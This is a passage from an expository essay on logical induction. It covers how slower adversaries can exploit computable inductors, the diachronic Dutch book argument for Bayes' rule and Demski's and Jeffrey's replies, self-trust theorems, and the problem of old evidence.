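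The 2016 algorithm is more vulnerable than this, because each day it assigns probability 0 to all but finitely many sentences. The adversary only has to find a theorem among those assigned 0.

A polynomial-time program can also find an error of at least 50 cents every day by naming χ_n with p = 1/2, but it doesn't determine whether the price is too high or too low. The slow program does, so it can buy theorems and sell anti-theorems, one bet at a time, and gain without limit.

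The adversary may not even have to calculate the prices. Suppose again that the digits of π in positions 2^n look random to every efficient trader, so that on day n the inductor gives each of the ten possible values of the 2^n-th digit a price of about 10 cents. An adversary with slightly more than 2^n steps can work out the digit and name the sentence that states its correct value. Every sentence it names is then a theorem priced at about 10 cents. This doesn't contradict provability induction, because the adversary's program doesn't run in polynomial time.

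Setting the prices at random, as Foster and Vohra's forecaster would, doesn't help either. If a program uses coin tosses to set the prices, another program can calculate each sentence's average price over all possible tosses to any accuracy. By inseparability, with a small margin for approximation, there is always a theorem with an average price of at most 0.51 or an anti-theorem with an average price of at least 0.49. The adversary can find it without knowing how the coins will land.

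The designer of the inductor can respond by allowing slower traders. The same construction works if traders may take, for example, 2^n steps on day n, and the resulting inductor would learn the digits in positions n² and many harder patterns. But a program still calculates its prices, so the same derivation applies and a still slower adversary can exploit it, just as any computable market has a computable adversary that can exploit it.

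## What is given up by not updating as a Bayesian

A logical inductor's prices settle because traders can profit from swings. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling to 40 cents and rising to 60. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would never risk more than 40 cents, and its gains would have no limit. A troll causes swings like these in a Bayesian's probabilities. She can't learn to damp them, because Bayes' rule makes her take the hundredth swing as seriously as the first.

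But there is also a betting argument for Bayes' rule. Someone who plans to depart from it can be made to lose money for certain, so a reasoner who gives up the rule needs to answer this argument.

### Bets before and after a proof

The argument comes from the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller. It uses a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bookie makes some of the bets before the evidence arrives and some afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with numbers, which we can apply to mathematics. Let S be a conjecture and T a lemma that someone will settle tomorrow. A mathematician gives S and T a probability of 1/5 each, and gives both being true 1/10. Her probability for S given T is therefore 1/2. But she plans to raise her probability for S to 0.6 if T turns out to be true. A bookie who knows this offers her three bets:

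1. Today, he sells her a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if T is true.
2. Today, he pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true. They cancel this deal if T is false.
3. Tomorrow, if T is true, he sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if S is true.

She considers each price fair when he offers it, but she loses 2 cents whatever happens.

| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
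|---|---|---|---|---|
| T is false | −2¢ | cancelled | not made | −2¢ |
| T and S are true | +8¢ | −50¢ | +40¢ | −2¢ |
| T is true, S is false | +8¢ | +50¢ | −60¢ | −2¢ |

In the second and third bets, she sells S at 50 cents and buys it back at 60, which costs her 10 cents if T is true. The first bet spreads this loss over both outcomes. If she planned to lower her probability to 0.4 instead, the bookie would reverse the second and third bets.

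She would also want to change her plan. Suppose that if T is true, a stranger will offer her a ticket tomorrow for 55 cents that pays $1 if S is true. By her present probabilities, the ticket would then be worth 50 cents, but she knows she will buy it. This gives her a 1/5 chance of losing 5 cents on average, so she should pay up to 1 cent today to prevent the purchase. A program that could edit its own code would have the same reason to replace its rule with Bayes' rule.

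Demski wanted a reasoner to learn from proofs by conditioning on them so that it would have this kind of reflective consistency. The trolling theorem showed that the reasoner he had designed this way might never settle its beliefs. Protection from trolls seemed to conflict with endorsing one's future beliefs, and Demski wrote that the success of his approach would depend on the argument for reflective consistency.

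### When nobody can predict the update

In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski objects that the betting argument assumes the bookie knows how the mathematician will update. Suppose that if T is true, she will spend the night on a long calculation about S, and she thinks it is equally likely to leave her probability for S at 0.6 or 0.4. The bookie makes the first two bets today. If she ends up at 0.6, he makes the third bet and she loses 2 cents as before. If she ends up at 0.4, she can buy S back for 40 cents after selling it for 50, and she gains 18 cents in total. The bookie could refuse to sell at 40 cents, but then his result would depend on whether S was true.

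Under her current probabilities, she has a 1/10 chance of gaining 18 cents and a 9/10 chance of losing 2 cents, so her expected gain is zero. Her new probability will differ from 1/2 whatever the calculation shows, but the bookie has no sure profit.

Demski's imaginary Bayesian replies that any definite rule for updating is predictable. That is true for someone with unlimited computing power, but the mathematician can know exactly which calculation she will do without knowing its result. A faster bookie could finish the calculation first and win money from her, but so could a bookie who had worked out a digit of π before she did.

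The argument also assumes that the mathematician expects to learn only whether T is true, but someone searching for proofs may not know what she will find. In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that the theorems behind such arguments need substantial assumptions about what evidence might turn up, and concludes that the arguments for Bayes' rule are invalid.

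Another reason for caution is that the same style of argument supports principles that are probably false. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses one of these, the Reflection Principle, under which you should adopt now any probability you know you will have later. A diachronic Dutch book argument supports it, but there are many convincing counterexamples. In Demski's, a pill scrambles your beliefs, and knowing that it will make you sure of S gives you no reason to believe S now.

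### Three kinds of endorsement

In June 2016 Demski decided that he had confused two ways a reasoner can endorse its future beliefs. Let P be the reasoner's present probabilities, and let P_b be the probabilities it will adopt if it sees evidence b, whether or not it gets them by Bayes' rule. Let P_new be its future probabilities, which it may not be able to predict.

- **Bayes-endorsement:** P_b(φ) = P(φ | b) for every sentence φ. The future beliefs match the present conditional probabilities.
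- **Plan-endorsement:** the plan with the highest expected utility under P_b also has the highest expected utility under P, given that P_new = P_b. The reasoner is content to let its future self choose.
- **Strong plan-endorsement:** P(φ | P_new = f and f(φ) = p) = p for every φ. If the reasoner knew what its future probabilities would be, it would adopt them now.

Strong plan-endorsement implies plan-endorsement, because a reasoner who learned that its future probabilities would be f would already use f to compare plans.

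It implies Bayes-endorsement only if the reasoner can predict its own reaction to the evidence. Suppose it is certain that seeing b will lead it to P_b, and that no other evidence would lead it there. Then "I see b" and "my future probabilities are P_b" are true in the same cases, apart from cases with probability 0. Conditioning on either gives the same result, so P(φ | b) = P(φ | P_new = P_b), which strong plan-endorsement makes equal to P_b(φ). (Demski states only the first condition. The second holds if seeing b makes the reasoner certain of b and the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another.)

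The mathematician with the overnight calculation can't predict how she will react to T. Her present probability for S is 0.6 given T and a future probability of 0.6, and 0.4 given T and a future probability of 0.4. So she trusts her future self completely about S and wouldn't pay to change what she will do. But her present probability for S given T alone is 1/2, which matches neither possible future probability, so Bayes-endorsement fails.

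A proof can start a long chain of further reasoning, so a limited reasoner is often in her position. Demski concluded that reflective consistency didn't require Bayes-endorsement after all. He suggested that a decision-maker might start with a very simple prior whose main feature was strong plan-endorsement of some good method of logical learning.

### What logical inductors keep

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor's conditional probability of φ given ψ on day n as P_n(φ and ψ)/P_n(ψ), capped at 1, and set it to 1 if ψ has a price of 0. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12.

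"Logical Induction" proves that if we condition a logical inductor on a sentence ψ every day, we get another logical inductor, whose axioms are the original ones plus ψ. We can also condition on the first n sentences of a list on day n, provided a polynomial-time program can write the list. We could therefore start with an inductor for pure logic and turn it into one for PA by conditioning on one more axiom each day.

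A computable Bayesian prior gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true. The inductor avoids this in the limit. If a program can print a list of sentences and the list is consistent with the inductor's axioms, the limiting prices give a positive probability to the whole list being true. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about computable priors, because no program can compute the limiting prices.

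The theorem about conditioning doesn't establish Bayes-endorsement. Today's price of φ given ψ need not equal the price of φ after the deductive process lists ψ, because traders will have done more computation by then. But today's price of φ must agree with the inductor's current expectation of its later price.

The inductor calculates an expected future price on day n by averaging the prices of n sentences. On day 10, these are "the future price will be above 0", "above 0.1", and so on up to "above 0.9". Let f(n) be a later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), such as day 2^n. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a list that a polynomial-time program can write, and suppose the axioms are strong enough to describe computations, as PA's are. Then the difference between φ_n's price on day n and its expected price for day f(n), calculated on day n, approaches 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and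 colleagues call this no expected net update.

The reason is again that a trader could otherwise profit. Suppose φ costs 60 cents today, while a ticket that pays tomorrow's price of φ costs 70 cents. A trader can buy φ, sell the ticket, and sell φ tomorrow for exactly what it owes on the ticket. It keeps the 10-cent difference whatever tomorrow's price is.

Another theorem, self-trust, concerns the inductor's probabilities conditional on its own future prices. Roughly, given that the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be above p, the probability of φ_n on day n is at least p, with an error that approaches 0. So even if a conjecture looks unlikely now, its probability given that the inductor will later price it above 95% should be at least about 95%. The conditions on f and the list are the same as before. The threshold p may change from day to day, and may depend on prices in the way a trader's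 orders do.

The exact statement replaces "more than p" with a gradual threshold. Each possible future price gets a weight, which is 0 up to p and rises steadily to 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small positive number that may also change daily. The theorem compares two weighted expectations:

expected value of (truth of φ_n × weight) ≥ p × expected value of the weight

up to the same vanishing error, where "truth" is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false.

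The threshold has to be gradual because of sentences like φ, "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If we know that the future price will be exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so its probability should be 0, not 1/2. Strong plan-endorsement is therefore too strong for a reasoner that understands such sentences. If we know only that the future price will be extremely close to 50 cents, a probability of about 1/2 is reasonable, and a logical inductor gives one.

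These guarantees hold only in the long run, and on any particular day the prices may allow a sure profit. A Bayesian who can calculate and follow her conditional probabilities avoids the diachronic Dutch book from the first day, and a reasoner who switches to logical induction gives up this protection.

### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had rejected the requirement to update by Bayes' rule long before logical induction. He called his view radical probabilism, and in a talk Demski described it as more or less the same insight that one gets from logical induction. Jeffrey agreed that a rational person's probabilities obey the laws of probability at each moment, but he dropped three assumptions about how they change:

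- Only observations can justify a change.
- An observer becomes certain of what she has observed.
- Learning about E leaves all probabilities conditional on E as they were. This is called rigidity.

Jeffrey didn't think that perception ever gives us certainty. Someone who sees a piece of cloth in dim light may become 80% sure that it is red without becoming certain of anything that explains the 80%. If she keeps rigidity, for both E and "not E", and her probability for E changes to q, her new probability for any A is

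P(A | E) × q + P(A | not E) × (1 − q)

The same rule can apply to mathematics. In the example with S and T, S has probability 1/2 given T and 1/8 given "not T". If a rule of thumb makes the mathematician 60% sure of T, her probability for S rises from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.35.

This rule makes results depend on order in a new way. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, with a 30% chance that both are true. If we raise B to 60% and then A to 60%, B ends up at about 61.5% and A at 60%. If we raise A first, these figures are swapped. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe uncertain evidence by a likelihood ratio, such as 3:2 in favour of B. Multiplying odds by ratios gives the same result in either order. Using ratios doesn't stop a troll, however, because the troll's announcements also multiply the odds.

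Jeffrey went further and allowed changes that break rigidity. Demski's example is someone who says that if she saw a convincing proof that P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), she wouldn't know what to think until she had considered it carefully. She has no conditional probabilities ready for this case.

This view allows almost any single change of mind, but over a series of changes the probabilities must eventually settle, and each present probability must equal its expected future value. Demski adds that a reasoner should follow Bayes' rule on average. The mathematician does this, since 0.6 and 0.4 average to her conditional probability of 1/2.

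Jeffrey wasn't concerned with computing power and didn't offer an algorithm. Demski thought logical uncertainty was the main reason to hold Jeffrey's view, and found it remarkable that Jeffrey had reached the view without thinking about logical uncertainty. Logical induction supplies an algorithm, but its prices obey the laws of probability only approximately at any given time.

### The Bayesian's replies

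A Bayesian can reply that Bayes' rule was meant for the logically omniscient. Someone who already knows every theorem gives "a implies t" probability 1, so a troll who announces it can't change her probabilities. On this view, trolling shows only that limited reasoners fall short of the ideal. But the reply leaves open what a limited reasoner should believe before she has a proof. If she starts with a computable prior and follows Bayes' rule exactly, she may be further from the omniscient answer after a thousand true announcements than she was at the start.

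She might instead look for a better prior. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski imagines an argument with Jeffrey about a coin. A Bayesian who considers every possible bias can learn the bias of any ordinary coin. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. The fraction of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6, and her estimate of the bias swings with it. She can add this pattern to her prior, and Jeffrey can look for another that she has missed. Demski doesn't know who would win in general.

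Eisenstat's prior shows that a reasoner can follow Bayes' rule exactly and also be impossible to troll, two aims that seemed to conflict in 2016. But his reasoner learns general patterns badly, and Demski suspects that any Bayesian solution will be either "really dumb" or impossible to compute. Nobody has proved this suspicion, though the filtered-evidence argument supports part of it.

### New hypotheses and old evidence

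The Bayesian has a stronger complaint about how logical inductors treat old evidence. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory couldn't explain it. Most people count this in favour of Einstein's theory. But a Bayesian who is already certain of the evidence can't raise any probability by conditioning on it again. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

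A Bayesian can answer that an ideal reasoner would have considered Einstein's theory from the beginning. When a limited reasoner thinks of a new hypothesis, she can calculate what its probability would have been if she had considered it all along. Suppose a new rule takes 20 bits to describe, so its initial odds are about one to a million. If it correctly predicts 40 past results that its rival treated as coin tosses, those results multiply its odds by 2^40, so she should immediately give it odds of about a million to one in favour.

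A logical inductor doesn't give a new trader credit for how well its rule fits past results. Once the deductive process has listed the 40 results and their prices have reached $1, nobody can profit by buying them. In the 2016 algorithm, if the trader who bets on the rule is number 100 on the list, its copy with a budget of $1 joins with a weight of 1/2^101. The trader has to gain influence from later bets.

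Old evidence deserves some discount, since the inventor of a rule may have designed it to fit that evidence. The Bayesian handles this by halving a rule's initial odds for each extra bit in its description. But people are bad at measuring the complexity of their own theories. Scientists generally give more credit for a successful prediction than for explaining a known result, but they still give some credit for the explanation.

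Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem. Their inductors get better at finding patterns in results they have already seen. A trader could search the old theorems for rules that fit them and bet on the best one. If such searches had been profitable before, the trader would have more money to bet on the next rule it found. Old evidence would then affect prices by influencing which rule the trader chose, although the rule would still get no direct credit for fitting that evidence.

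Since 2024, people on the forums where many of these ideas first appeared have debated whether logical induction could replace Bayesian reasoning as a general account of scientific knowledge. A trader resembles a scientific theory in some ways that a Bayesian hypothesis doesn't. It can make predictions about only one subject, much as conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Several traders can also be right at once, whereas Bayesian hypotheses compete for a fixed total of probability.

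The comparison is weaker for a trader's wealth, which is a poor measure of truth. Splitting a nearly correct theory's money among a hundred slight variations would leave each about as accurate as the original but with only a hundredth of the money. The initial budgets in the 2016 algorithm are also largely arbitrary.

Scientists also build new theories by repairing old ones, and a repaired theory keeps much of the credit that the original earned. The 2016 algorithm has no such process, so a trader that is a small repair of a successful one still starts with the low weight set by its own place on the list.
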